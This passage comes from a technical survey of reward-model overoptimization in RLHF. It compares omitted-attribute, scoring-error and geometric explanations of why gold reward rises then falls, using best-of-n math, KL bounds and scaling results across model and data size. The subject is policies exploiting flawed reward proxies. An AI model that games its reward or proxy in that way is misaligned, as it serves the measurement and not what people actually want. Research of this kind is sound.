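The exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponential, so taking logarithms gives E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. Choosing t to minimize the right-hand side gives E[Z] ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

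For example, if M = 300,000 and p = 0.001, then log(1 + 2pM) is 6.4, and no policy can gain more than 3.58σ however far it moves. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this limit only to 3.77σ. The KL budget is the tighter constraint up to 6.4 nats, after which the amount of data limits the gain.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can nearly reach the limit. If the developer uses the M comparisons to label every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, the labels give a complete ranking of the set. When M and the amount of relevant data are both large, a policy using this ranking comes within a factor of √2 of the limit. In their experiments, the highest gold reward grew roughly in proportion to √(log M).

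#### Why a shortage of data doesn't by itself cause a fall

The limit levels off as K increases but never decreases. Aouad and colleagues warn that a larger budget risks overoptimization, but their theorem doesn't imply this. A step in their proof shows what else has to go wrong for overoptimization to occur.

The proof uses the posterior mean as the proxy, which is each response's expected gold reward given all the comparisons. If a policy chooses a response using only the comparisons and the prompt, the expected gold reward of its choice is, by definition, that response's proxy score. Averaged over all its choices, the policy's expected gold reward therefore equals its expected proxy reward. A larger KL budget only adds to the policies available, so the highest attainable expected proxy reward can't decrease, and neither can the expected gold reward of the policy that attains it.

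Optimizing this proxy might stop helping, but it would never do harm on average. A fall therefore requires a proxy that lacks information and is also miscalibrated, meaning that it overstates the quality of the responses that optimization selects.

Two answers illustrate the difference. Suppose that gold rewards are standard normal, and that the data measure the first answer's reward exactly, at 3, and the second's at 5 with an error whose standard deviation is 3. A proxy that takes both measurements at face value scores the second answer higher. But the posterior mean of the second answer's reward is only 5/(1 + 9) = 0.5, because a score of 5 from such a noisy measurement is mostly error. Standard reward-model training fits one set of scores to the labels and does little to pull scores toward the average where comparisons are scarce.

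The same condition applies to omitted attributes. If a method only chooses among the initial policy's responses by score, omission causes a fall only if the proxy also gets the average value of high-scoring responses wrong. In the earlier example of a proxy that rewards detail and ignores ease of reading, average gold reward rises with the amount of detail at first and then declines. A calibrated proxy based only on the amount of detail would follow that curve and stop rewarding extra detail once the average began to decline. Best-of-n would then do no harm, even though the proxy would still omit ease of reading.

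The model's weakest assumption is that rewards are independent, because reward models could not generalize if that were true. Aouad and colleagues tested their proxies on new prompts with newly sampled responses, almost none of which can have appeared in the comparisons. Under a literal reading of the theory, almost no gain would then be possible. They describe p as a stylized measure of how well the data carry over to new prompts, but they don't measure it, so the theory can't predict the distance at which a particular reward model stops providing useful information.

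#### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund and colleagues use a similar model to ask how much information a proxy must contain before an extremely capable agent can safely maximize it. As in the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Any given outcome is also achievable only in some circumstances, which the agent knows but the designer doesn't. Let q be the highest chance, over all outcomes, that an agent trying to bring one about would succeed. Let v be the lowest acceptable average reward, and let w be a measure of how well the agent does by maximizing an arbitrary reward function (its average true reward plus half a standard deviation). The number of bits of information about the true reward in a safe proxy is then at least

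(1/q) · [v log₂(v/w) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w))].

The term in brackets reflects how hard it is to identify one acceptable outcome. It is multiplied by 1/q because that outcome will usually be unattainable, so the proxy has to identify many alternatives. If v = 0.5, w = 0.01 and q is one in a million, the result is about 2.3 million bits. The label on one comparison carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least about 2.3 million comparisons.

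Unlike the theory of Aouad and colleagues, this model includes limited generalization. In a second theorem, the agent generalizes perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes but not between them. The bound has the same form, but q is now the highest chance of reaching any one cluster. If similar outcomes tend to be achievable in the same circumstances, q hardly changes and generalization helps little.

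In this model, the proxy can depend on any feature of an outcome. Maximizing the proxy is dangerous, even if it takes every attribute into account, because it contains too little information about what people want. But the theorem covers only an agent that maximizes the proxy fully, so it doesn't predict an overoptimization curve.

### Wrong exchange rates

A proxy can also do harm when it includes every attribute and the agent measures each one perfectly. Cross and colleagues study these "trade-off proxies", which the omitted-attribute model doesn't cover. They define one as any continuous function that strictly increases in every attribute people care about.

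One of their examples has two attributes, a and b, with a true utility of 2a + b and a proxy of a + 2b. Suppose resources limit the attributes to a² + b² ≤ 100, and a system starts with a = 10 and b = 0. It then moves along the edge of the feasible set in the direction that raises the proxy.

| a | b | Proxy a + 2b | True utility 2a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 8.94 | 4.47 | 17.89 | 22.36 |
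| 7.07 | 7.07 | 21.21 | 21.21 |
| 4.47 | 8.94 | 22.36 | 17.89 |

True utility rises, peaks and ends below where it started, as it does in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example, and for much the same reason. At first, b is so low that even a proxy that overvalues it moves resources in the right direction. Later, the proxy keeps moving resources to b after true utility has peaked.

Theorem 6.1, the paper's main result for attributes, determines how low true utility can be after full optimization if the feasible set is bounded. The limit depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. For any level η below the highest possible utility, there is a trade-off proxy whose full optimization guarantees true utility of η or less if and only if some state on the frontier has utility of η or less.

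One direction of the proof is fairly intuitive. A trade-off proxy values every attribute, so full optimization always leads to the frontier and can't end lower than the frontier's worst state. The other direction requires constructing, for any state on the frontier, a strictly increasing function whose only maximum is at that state.

In the example, the worst state on the frontier is a = 0, b = 10, with a true utility of 10. A proxy that omits a ends in this state, while a proxy that includes a but gives b 100 times as much weight ends at a true utility of 10.2. In terms of the outcome, omitting an attribute is therefore the extreme case of giving it too little weight, and an experimenter who saw only gold and proxy reward couldn't tell the two apart.

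Including every attribute in the proxy gives some protection. The worst state in the feasible set here is a = b = 0, and no trade-off proxy leads there. More generally, Cross and colleagues show that full optimization can end at the lowest utility in the feasible set only if the set has an unusual shape. It must contain a state that, compared with any other state, is neither better in every respect nor worse in every respect. They also stress that they have shown only that harmful proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

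### Which errors reinforcement learning acts on

Best-of-n finds an overrated response as soon as it draws one. Reinforcement learning works more gradually, and an error's effect depends on how probable the response already is. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze this for policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. In their simplest case, training changes a response's logit (the number that determines its probability) at the rate

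π(y) × [r(y) − average reward],

where π(y) is the response's current probability and r(y) is its proxy reward. An error on a very improbable response therefore has little effect at first, even if the error is large. An error that leaves a response's score below the average is usually harmless too, because the policy moves away from that response anyway.

Shang and colleagues prove that if a proxy and the true reward differ only on sufficiently improbable responses, training on either gives nearly the same policy for a given length of time. The maximum probability allowed for those responses shrinks exponentially with training time, so rare errors that are safe to ignore early in training may not be later. This fits a curve that rises before it falls, although the theorem doesn't show that the errors must eventually do damage.

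Some errors in the proxy can help training. In one of their simulations, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre but more common one has 0.8, and all others have −1. Training on these true rewards first moves nearly all the probability to the mediocre response and then stalls there, for arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy goes straight to the best one. A policy trained on the gold reward could therefore level off too, so a plateau in gold reward, like the one Wang and colleagues found in their near-replication, doesn't by itself show that the proxy is faulty.

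If only some errors matter, counting them all should be a poor way to judge a reward model. To test this, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and used a separate reward model as the true reward. They compared the usual measure, the share of preference pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, with a version that does not penalize mistakes about responses scoring below the policy's average. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better, but the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving less weight to mistakes about improbable responses, which also follows from the theory, did not consistently help.

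## Shape and onset: where the views predict different curves

A gold-reward curve that rises and then falls is compatible with both omitted attributes and scoring errors. To tell them apart, we need to look at why the curve rises, how it turns, how steeply it falls and where it ends.

### Why gold reward rises first

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, true utility is sure to rise at first only if the optimizer wastes nothing and the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, correctly weighted. Gao and colleagues didn't select attributes for their reward models, but they trained the models on pairs of responses from the initial policy, which has much the same effect as selecting them.

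The reason is easiest to see for best-of-2. Suppose the proxy ranks a fraction a of response pairs correctly. Let m₁ be the average difference in gold reward within those pairs, and m₂ the average difference within the pairs it gets wrong. Keeping the response with the higher proxy score then changes average gold reward by

½ [a·m₁ − (1 − a)·m₂].

If a is 0.65, m₁ is 1.2 standard deviations and m₂ is 1.0, the gain is about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for a perfect proxy. Misranked pairs mostly have similar gold rewards, so m₂ is usually smaller than m₁. Optimizing against a proxy that beats chance on new pairs from the initial policy therefore nearly always raises gold reward at first.

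Training on these pairs also guards against omissions that would do harm immediately. In an earlier example, each unit of the proxy x lowered an omitted attribute z by 1.5 units, so gold reward fell from the first step. If a reward model were trained on that policy's responses, those with a high x would lose most of their comparisons, and the model would learn to give them low scores instead of rewarding x.

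The attributes that a reward model learns most easily also resemble the sensitive attributes of Theorem 3, if KL distance is treated as the limited resource. Suppose gold reward is a weighted sum of independent, normally distributed attributes. Tilting the policy toward one attribute adds √2·w·s of gold reward per unit of d, where w is the attribute's weight and s is its standard deviation. An attribute with a large w·s also determines the outcome of most comparisons, so the comparisons provide the most evidence about it.

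Best-of-n also can't severely reduce an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, as the worst optimizer in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does. It only selects among sampled responses, so an omitted attribute changes only to the extent that it varies with the proxy score.

None of this favors omission over error, because a proxy that equals gold reward plus independent error also beats chance and so produces a rise. An immediate fall would be more informative, because independent error can't cause one. Khalaf and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with proxies of 44 million parameters, some of them trained with 25 percent label noise. Their description of the results includes a proxy that is "always at odds with the true reward," for which the best policy is the initial one.

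### How the curve turns

In the recommender example, utility peaks where one more unit of resource adds as much utility through the attributes the proxy includes as through those it omits. This balance shifts gradually, so the curve is rounded at the top. Moving the proxy one unit to either side of the peak lowers utility only from 20 to about 19.9.

The same model can also produce a sharp corner. In Neth's happiness-and-beauty example, an optimizer that starts with both attributes at 2 uses up its spare resources when happiness reaches 4. Each further unit of happiness then lowers beauty by four units, so the slope of true utility drops from +1 to −3.

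Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the whole phenomenon to corners of this kind. They study small decision problems in which an agent moves between states and chooses an action in each. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so it is linear in them. The possible occupancy measures form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces.

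An optimizer that always takes the steepest route up the proxy starts inside this solid and moves in a straight line. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, true reward rises along that line. Eventually the route meets a face and turns to follow it. True reward can then begin to fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the face. The route turns again at each new face, and true reward may begin to fall there too.

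Like the omitted-attribute model, this explanation requires a limit on what the policy can do. It doesn't require a missing attribute or diminishing returns, because both rewards are linear.

To see how often true reward falls, Karwowski and colleagues generated grid worlds, trees and random environments. For each one, they drew two random reward functions, treated the first as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions. They optimized each proxy at a range of strengths. True reward fell from its best value in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, and in the rest it typically rose throughout. The percentage depends on how they blended the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often reward models fail. But the results show that a wrong proxy often causes no downturn, even at full optimization.

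Their geometry also limits where a fall can begin. If the true reward is at an angle θ from the proxy, it can fall only where the proxy rises, per unit of distance, at less than sin θ times its fastest possible rate. At 30 degrees, that limit is half the fastest rate. An optimizer that stops as soon as the proxy slows to this limit therefore never overoptimizes. In their experiments, this rule prevented every fall but lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it stops as soon as any reward within θ of the proxy could fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising.

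If the boundary explanation holds for language models, proxy reward might slow sharply just as gold reward starts to fall. Gao and colleagues instead found that proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d, apart from an early bend. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the rule uses straight-line distance between occupancy measures, and d is a different quantity.

#### Smooth or sharp?

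The measured curves are smooth at their peaks. Both formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted have rounded peaks, and Lambert describes their best-of-n gold reward as flattening before it falls. The peak is also broad. If the best-of-n parabola peaks at 5 nats, gold reward stays within 10 percent of its maximum from about 2.3 to 8.7 nats. An experimenter can therefore measure the peak's height much more precisely than its position.

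Smoothness doesn't rule out an underlying corner, however, because best-of-n would round it off. Let g(u) again be the average gold reward of responses at proxy rank u. The slope of the best-of-n curve, as n increases, is

∫₀¹ g′(u) · uⁿ · |log u| du,

where g′ is the slope of g. This is a weighted sum of the slopes of g, and the weights center on roughly the top 2/n of responses. But 90 percent of the weight is spread over a thirteenfold range of ranks, which corresponds to about 2.6 nats. A sharp corner in g therefore becomes a gentle bend in the measured curve.

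Khalaf and colleagues sampled 60,000 responses to one prompt and set the true reward equal to the proxy except among the top-scoring responses, where it fell linearly as the proxy rose. True reward under best-of-n still rose and then fell as n grew. When the disagreement affected only the top 5 percent of responses, it already hurt true reward at n = 50. From about that point, a method that sometimes picks a lower-scoring response achieved 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n.

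Averaging over prompts smooths the curve further, because the curves for individual prompts turn at different values of n. Reinforcement learning on a single task may be less smooth. Gao and colleagues mention that Pan and colleagues found phase transitions, or sudden shifts, in some of the other environments they studied.

#### One peak or several?

The same integral shows when a best-of-n curve has only one peak. Suppose that g rises up to some rank u₀ and falls above it. Increasing n shifts weight toward the higher ranks, so once the negative slopes above u₀ outweigh the positive slopes below it, they do so for every larger n, and the curve can't turn upward again.

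The single-turn theorem of Khalaf and colleagues lacks this condition. Their proof uses a result about how often a weighted average can change sign as the weights shift. That result requires the averaged function to stay fixed, but the function in their proof changes with the weights. With the condition added, the theorem holds for tilted policies too.

An omitted attribute whose harm grows steadily meets this condition, so it produces a curve with one peak. Rare scoring errors of equal size don't meet it, which is why gold reward fell and then recovered in the earlier 10-point bonus example. The measured best-of-n averages fit a single-peaked formula up to about 10 nats. This is evidence against rare errors of equal size, but not against errors of varying size, which need not lead to a recovery. Omission can also produce a second peak if the optimizer exhausts one omitted attribute before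 starting on the next.

More general theory does not guarantee a peak. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) note that earlier analyses of best-of-n described the tradeoff between reward and KL distance but did not guarantee good results when the reward model differs from the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues describe the paper as proving that best-of-n suffers from reward hacking when n is large. That can't apply to every imperfect proxy, since one that only adds a constant to the true reward does no harm at any n. The result therefore shows what can happen, and the curve for a particular reward model still depends on g.

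### How steeply it falls

After their peaks, the two fitted formulas and the recommender example fall quite differently. The table rescales each curve so that the distance from the start to the peak and the gain at the peak are both 1. Distance is d for the fitted formulas and, for the recommender, the increase in the proxy from its starting value of 2. These distances are comparable if proxy reward is proportional to d.

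| Distance from start | Best-of-n formula | Reinforcement-learning formula | Recommender example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 1.52 | 0.73 | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.61 | Already ended |
| 3 | −3 | −0.30 | Already ended |

The recommender has lost its entire gain at a distance of 1.5, where three-quarters of the gain would remain under the best-of-n formula. Neither fitted formula drops this sharply.

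The cliff comes from the squared cost in the example. When content diversity is close to zero, cutting it further frees almost no resources, so each small increase in revenue requires a much larger cut. Other cost functions produce gentler falls. Let P be an attribute in the proxy and Q an omitted one, let true utility be P + Q, and suppose limited resources impose the constraint Q + cP² ≤ H. Once the optimizer reaches this limit, utility is H + P − cP², which is a parabola. Replacing P² with P log P gives the reinforcement-learning shape, at least for P above 1. The omitted-attribute model can match either fitted formula, so the shape of one curve is poor evidence for the model.

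#### Two formulas from one model

Matching both formulas at once is harder. Both methods optimized the same kind of proxy against the same gold model, so they should share the same attributes, utility function and cost.

Suppose the two methods also moved through the same sequence of attribute levels. Gold reward would then depend only on proxy reward, and the curves plotted against d could differ only because one method gains proxy reward faster per unit of d. If proxy reward is proportional to d under both methods, one curve must be a stretched copy of the other. But a parabola cannot be stretched into d(α − β log d), because stretching either curve changes only its coefficients.

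A single cost function can therefore produce both formulas only if the two methods take different paths or if proxy reward curves enough to account for the difference. Proxy reward does curve slightly under best-of-n, which gives the second possibility some support. The two formulas also give similar curves near the peak, differing by at most 14 percent of the peak height between 0.5 and 1.5 times the distance to it. Rafailov and colleagues couldn't distinguish the two shapes in their own data.

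Plotting gold reward against proxy reward is a better test, because it removes any difference in how quickly the methods use up KL distance. If both methods took the same path, their curves would coincide. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning still peaks higher, and stretching the horizontal axis can't produce that difference, whatever the relation between proxy reward and d. The published comparison cuts off the reinforcement-learning curves at a proxy reward of 1.6, so it doesn't show whether the declines would match beyond that point.

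Even within reinforcement learning, policies with the same proxy reward can differ in gold reward, depending on how they were trained. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL distance, but its gold reward did not measurably improve. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

An ideal version of reinforcement learning would stay much closer to best-of-n than PPO does. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, a variant of best-of-n that draws the number of samples at random instead of fixing it. If proxy scores are uniformly distributed, it comes within about 0.007 nats of the tilted policy at the same average proxy reward, so simple sampling can nearly match the best possible trade-off between proxy reward and KL. This suggests that the separate reinforcement-learning formula reflects the path PPO takes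 in practice, which the omitted-attribute model does not specify.

The omitted-attribute model can explain the higher peak. Reinforcement learning can build up kinds of response that the initial policy almost never produces. Some of these may raise the rewarded attributes while reducing the omitted ones less, which would delay the point where the trade-off becomes harmful. The error view can explain the peak just as easily, because new kinds of response can expose different mistakes in the reward model. In a forum post about the work, Gao and colleagues say they suspect that their formulas have deeper theoretical reasons, but we can't tell from the higher peak which view would provide them.

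### Where the curve ends

The unlimited loss that Gao and colleagues read into β is an extrapolation, and for best-of-n it can't be right.

As n grows, best-of-n settles on the response with the highest proxy score. If responses have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so this response has a finite gold score and lies at a finite KL distance. The gold-score curve must therefore depart from the parabola and level off. The final level could be high or low. For the riddle about what holds water, the answer with the highest proxy score among 30,000 had a gold score well above average.

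Checking whether gold reward ends up below its starting level is more useful. Independent error can't cause such a drop if the method only reweights responses by score, but an omitted attribute can, as in the earlier example with detail and ease of reading.

Under the fitted best-of-n formula, gold reward returns to its starting level at four times the KL distance of its peak. A 10-nat experiment can therefore reach that level only if gold reward peaked by 2.5 nats, or about n = 32. Gao and colleagues show the ends of their curves only in plots and don't discuss whether gold reward fell back to its starting level for any proxy. This is most likely to have happened with the smallest proxies, if gold reward peaked early enough. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, a policy whose gold reward peaks at 10 nats would have to continue to about 74 nats before gold reward returned to its starting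 level.

Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether gold reward falls below its starting value. In the near-replication by Wang and colleagues, it ended close to its peak. Mahmoud and colleagues provide the clearest case of such a fall, since their judges mostly preferred the original model's answers overall. But their proxy was a written rubric, and they trained with reinforcement learning, which can do more than reweight existing responses.

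Best-of-n is a cleaner test because it only reweights responses. Khalaf and colleagues used a dataset with 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, all scored by the gold model, which is enough to reach about 8.4 nats. Under the fitted formula, if a proxy's gold reward peaks at n = 21 or earlier, that reward should have fallen below its starting level by that point. We can check this without the formula by comparing the average gold reward of the responses the proxy ranks first with the average over all responses.

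If a proxy's top-ranked responses were worse than average, that would rule out purely independent error, but not scoring errors that favor bad responses.

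## How the curves change with model size, data and corrections

A family of gold-reward curves is harder to explain than a single curve because α and β can both change when researchers enlarge the reward model or train it on more comparisons. An explanation that predicts one coefficient correctly may still be wrong about the other.

### What a more complete proxy should do

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model doesn't include KL distance or reward-model size, so it makes no predictions here without extra assumptions. The illustration below is not from any of the papers. It extends the earlier example about detail and ease of reading to many attributes.

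Suppose people value L attributes equally, and the attributes are independent and standard normal across the initial policy's responses. Gold reward is the sum of the attributes divided by √L, which gives it unit variance. The proxy is the sum of only J of them, divided by √J.

Tilting the policy toward the proxy raises average proxy reward by √2·d, as before. The J attributes share this rise equally, so each goes up by √2·d/√J. Gold reward therefore rises by J times this amount, divided by √L:

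gain = √(2J/L) · d.

A complete proxy, with J = L, gains 1.41d, which is the limit that Aouad and colleagues proved for any policy when gold reward is normal. If L = 16, a proxy with 4 of the attributes gains 0.71 gold standard deviations per unit of d, and a proxy with 9 gains 1.06. (Best-of-n slopes are 5 to 10 percent lower for n up to 1,000.)

So far the omitted attributes stay at their average, and gold reward never falls. To produce a fall, suppose that each omitted attribute also drops by c(x² − 1), where x is the proxy score, just as ease of reading did. There are L − J of them, and the average of x² − 1 after tilting is 2d², so

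α = √(2J/L) and β = 2c(L − J)/√L.

The table uses L = 16 and c = 0.05.

| Attributes in the proxy | α | β | Onset (nats) | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 1.06 | 0.175 | 9.2 | 1.61 |
| 16 | 1.41 | 0 | none | no peak |

Adding five attributes raises the early slope α by half, cuts the loss coefficient β by about 40 percent and moves the onset from 1.4 to 9.2 nats. J determines both coefficients, so they must change together, with β = 2c√L · (1 − α²/2). On these assumptions, a fall in β while α stays constant is evidence against the omitted-attribute explanation.

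The assumption that all attributes are alike matters a good deal, though. An attribute adds to α only to the extent that it varies among the initial policy's responses. If a proxy captures half the variance of gold reward, α is 1.00, and capturing an attribute that accounts for another 1% of the variance raises α only to 1.01. Yet heavy optimization may damage that attribute the most. For instance, very few of the initial policy's responses are unreadably long, so a reward model that learns to penalize unreadable length will have a much lower β but almost the same α.

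### Reward-model size

When Gao and colleagues varied only the proxy's size, the measured β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The decline was roughly linear in the logarithm of the parameter count. They interpret this as a steady improvement in the reward model's robustness.

In the illustration, a straight line like this would mean that every tenfold increase in size adds the same number of attributes, which the omitted-attribute model gives no reason to expect. In the experiment, the line might end where the proxy is as large as the gold model, since a proxy of that size could in principle represent everything the gold model responds to, and β could then reach zero.

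The results for α are mixed. For best-of-n, α also changes smoothly with size. It should rise, because a proxy that ranks more of the initial policy's responses correctly gains more from the first few samples. For reinforcement learning, however, Gao and colleagues found that they could use the same α for every proxy and vary only β.

In the reinforcement-learning formula, α is the gold reward at d = 1, so a constant α means that optimizing against the 3-million-parameter proxy raises gold reward as much over the first nat as optimizing against the 3-billion-parameter one. In the illustration, gold reward at d = 1 rises from 0.41 with 4 attributes to 0.89 with 9, which doesn't match this part of the results.

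The constant α under PPO seems more likely to come from how PPO moves the policy, or from the formula itself, which is least reliable at short distances, than from larger proxies learning only attributes that barely vary at the start. That last explanation would make α constant for best-of-n too, because both methods use reward models of the same sizes, trained in the same way. The error view doesn't easily explain the constant α either, because if gold and proxy reward are jointly normal, the early slope is √2 times the correlation between them, whether noise or omission has lowered that correlation.

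With α fixed, modest changes in β have large effects. As an illustration, if α is 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak in gold reward from 20 to 106 nats and raises the gain at the peak from 1.8 to 3.1.

Newer experiments also find that larger reward models help. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to write stories, using judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Among judges that gave only a verdict, the 14-billion-parameter one produced the best policy, so extra capacity still helped when the judge was larger than the policy. Judges that reasoned first improved less regularly with size, and the 8-billion-parameter one (peak rating 1507) did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one (1451).

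Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal validation loss would hold up equally well under optimization, whatever their size and training data. The 2022 results weakly supported this. But in the story-writing experiments, a judge saved after 250 training steps trained a better policy than one saved after 300, even though it agreed with the gold judge on fewer held-out pairs (79.2 percent versus 82.3 percent). This makes sense if accuracy on ordinary pairs mostly determines α, since such pairs contain few of the responses that determine β.

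### Amount of training data

In the 2022 experiments, reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that point, more data improved all of them and reduced overoptimization. Larger models generally improved faster. They didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to reach the threshold, although Gao and colleagues mention other internal results that contradict this.

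Training the reward model for four passes over the same data instead of one barely reduced its loss and did not change the gold reward after optimization. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes brought it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. Random guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693.

The proxies probably needed thousands of comparisons because they first had to learn to recognize what the gold model was responding to. A lack of statistical evidence doesn't explain the threshold well. In the example with 16 equal attributes, the difference between two responses in any one attribute has a correlation of about 0.2 with the label, which is four times the sampling error with 400 comparisons. A model that already had the attributes as features could therefore learn to reward them from a few hundred comparisons.

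Gao and colleagues found that α and β change less regularly with the amount of data than with model size, and they fitted no law relating them to the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues studied this relationship by training proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew in proportion to √(log M) plus a constant, where M is the number of comparisons, as their information bound had suggested. The table shows how much of the variation in the peak each candidate law explained for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy under best-of-n.

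| Peak gold reward grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

These results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They hardly distinguish √(log M) from log M, because the two are nearly linearly related over this range. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M) did (0.954 against 0.951). Statistical tests favored √(log M) only for the proxies of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with noiseless labels.

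The 2,000-comparison threshold does not clearly appear here. The ten proxies in the fit are evenly spaced in √(log M), so about three had 2,000 comparisons or fewer. If the peak had stayed flat up to 2,000 comparisons and then risen in a straight line, R² would have been about 0.96. These proxies started from much newer pretrained models, which may already have had the features that the 2022 models had to learn.

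In this experiment, datasets with more comparisons also had more prompts and allowed more training steps. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons and each step used 600, so the datasets ranged from two prompts and one step to 1,000 prompts and 500 steps. The law may therefore describe the effect of prompt variety or training length as much as the effect of the number of labels.

The omitted-attribute model is consistent with a slowly rising peak but doesn't predict one. In the illustration, the peak is 0.42 with 4 attributes in the proxy, 0.75 with 6, 1.25 with 8 and 2.08 with 10. If the number of attributes in the proxy rose steadily with log M, the peak would rise faster and faster. To match the measurements, each additional attribute would have to require far more data than the one before. That is plausible if reward models learn the most obvious attributes first, but this assumption about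 learning isn't part of the omitted-attribute model.

#### Attributes that data can't add

More data should help only if the reward model can represent what it is missing. In the example about detail, gold reward is x − 0.2(x² − 1), where x is the amount of detail, and the proxy is a straight line in x. With more comparisons, the proxy's slope gets closer to its best value on the initial policy's responses, but that value is positive, so the proxy still rewards detail without limit. Gold reward therefore peaks at 3.1 nats whether there are ten thousand comparisons or ten million.

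If the reward model can also represent x², the same comparisons are enough to train it into the calibrated proxy described earlier. The squared term has a standard deviation of 0.28 across ordinary responses, compared with 1 for the linear term, so it affects many labels.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that, with unlimited data, a reward model converges to its best approximation of human judgment on the initial policy's responses. If the model can't represent that judgment exactly, the best approximation generally differs for a later policy, and more data doesn't reduce the difference.

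If a small reward model cannot represent some attribute, its β should level off at a positive value as its data increase, while a larger model's β continues to fall. Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n for every combination of reward-model size and dataset size, but they plot α and β against dataset size only as averages over all the reward models. Those averages would hide any levelling off that occurred only in the smallest models. Their 12-million-parameter proxy did improve with more data, so at least part of what it lacked was something it could represent but had not yet learned.

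### Policy size

Policy size had little effect on overoptimization in the 2022 experiments. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, using proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger policy gave better answers from the start and gained less from optimization. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, although the researchers had thought the larger one might overoptimize sooner.

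The recommender example from the omitted-attribute model reproduces the larger policy's smaller gain but not the position of its peak. A system that starts with a proxy value of 2 gains 4 units of utility before utility peaks at a proxy value of 10. One that starts at 6 has higher initial utility and gains only 1.2, but it reaches the peak after half the distance. This comparison assumes that the larger policy starts further along the same curve. A larger policy might instead be better at everything, which would correspond to a larger resource budget, and the peak could then be anywhere.

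Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, points out that the result is based on two policy sizes. Canale contrasts it with direct alignment algorithms, where Rafailov and colleagues found less overoptimization in a 6.9-billion-parameter model than in a 1-billion-parameter one. In these algorithms, the policy also defines the implicit reward, so a larger policy means a larger proxy.

Two experiments from 2026 extend the range of model sizes and reach different results. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical run with the weaker verifier, using policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. All three ended with similar verifier scores. The three frontier judges scored the larger policies higher, but the share of criteria newly credited by the verifier that the judges rejected grew at a similar rate for every size. This agrees with the 2022 result.

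Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked earlier when the judge was a 4-billion-parameter model that reasoned before judging. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while the 0.6- and 1.7-billion ones were still near their best when the recorded training ended at about step 460. Larger policies may simply change more in each step. Without reliable KL values, there is no way to tell whether the declines would begin at the same point on the axis that Gao and colleagues used.

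### Holding omitted attributes fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell follow their theorems about harm with two remedies. In the first, the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. Every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility, provided that the proxy equals true utility with the omitted attributes held at their starting values (Proposition 2).

This prevents harm but may also prevent any benefit. The recommender example starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1, diversity and well-being at 7, and no unused resources, so the proxy can't rise while diversity and well-being are frozen.

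The procedure in Proposition 5 avoids this by also changing the proxy as optimization proceeds. At each stage, the proxy contains the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the robot freezes the rest. In the example, the robot might first trade diversity against revenue, with the other two attributes frozen. Diversity and revenue both end at 5, and utility rises from 16 to 18. Trading well-being against engagement quality then brings those to 5 as well, and utility reaches its maximum of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best feasible outcome if utility is concave, the constraint is convex and Theorem 2's compactness condition holds.

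### KL penalties

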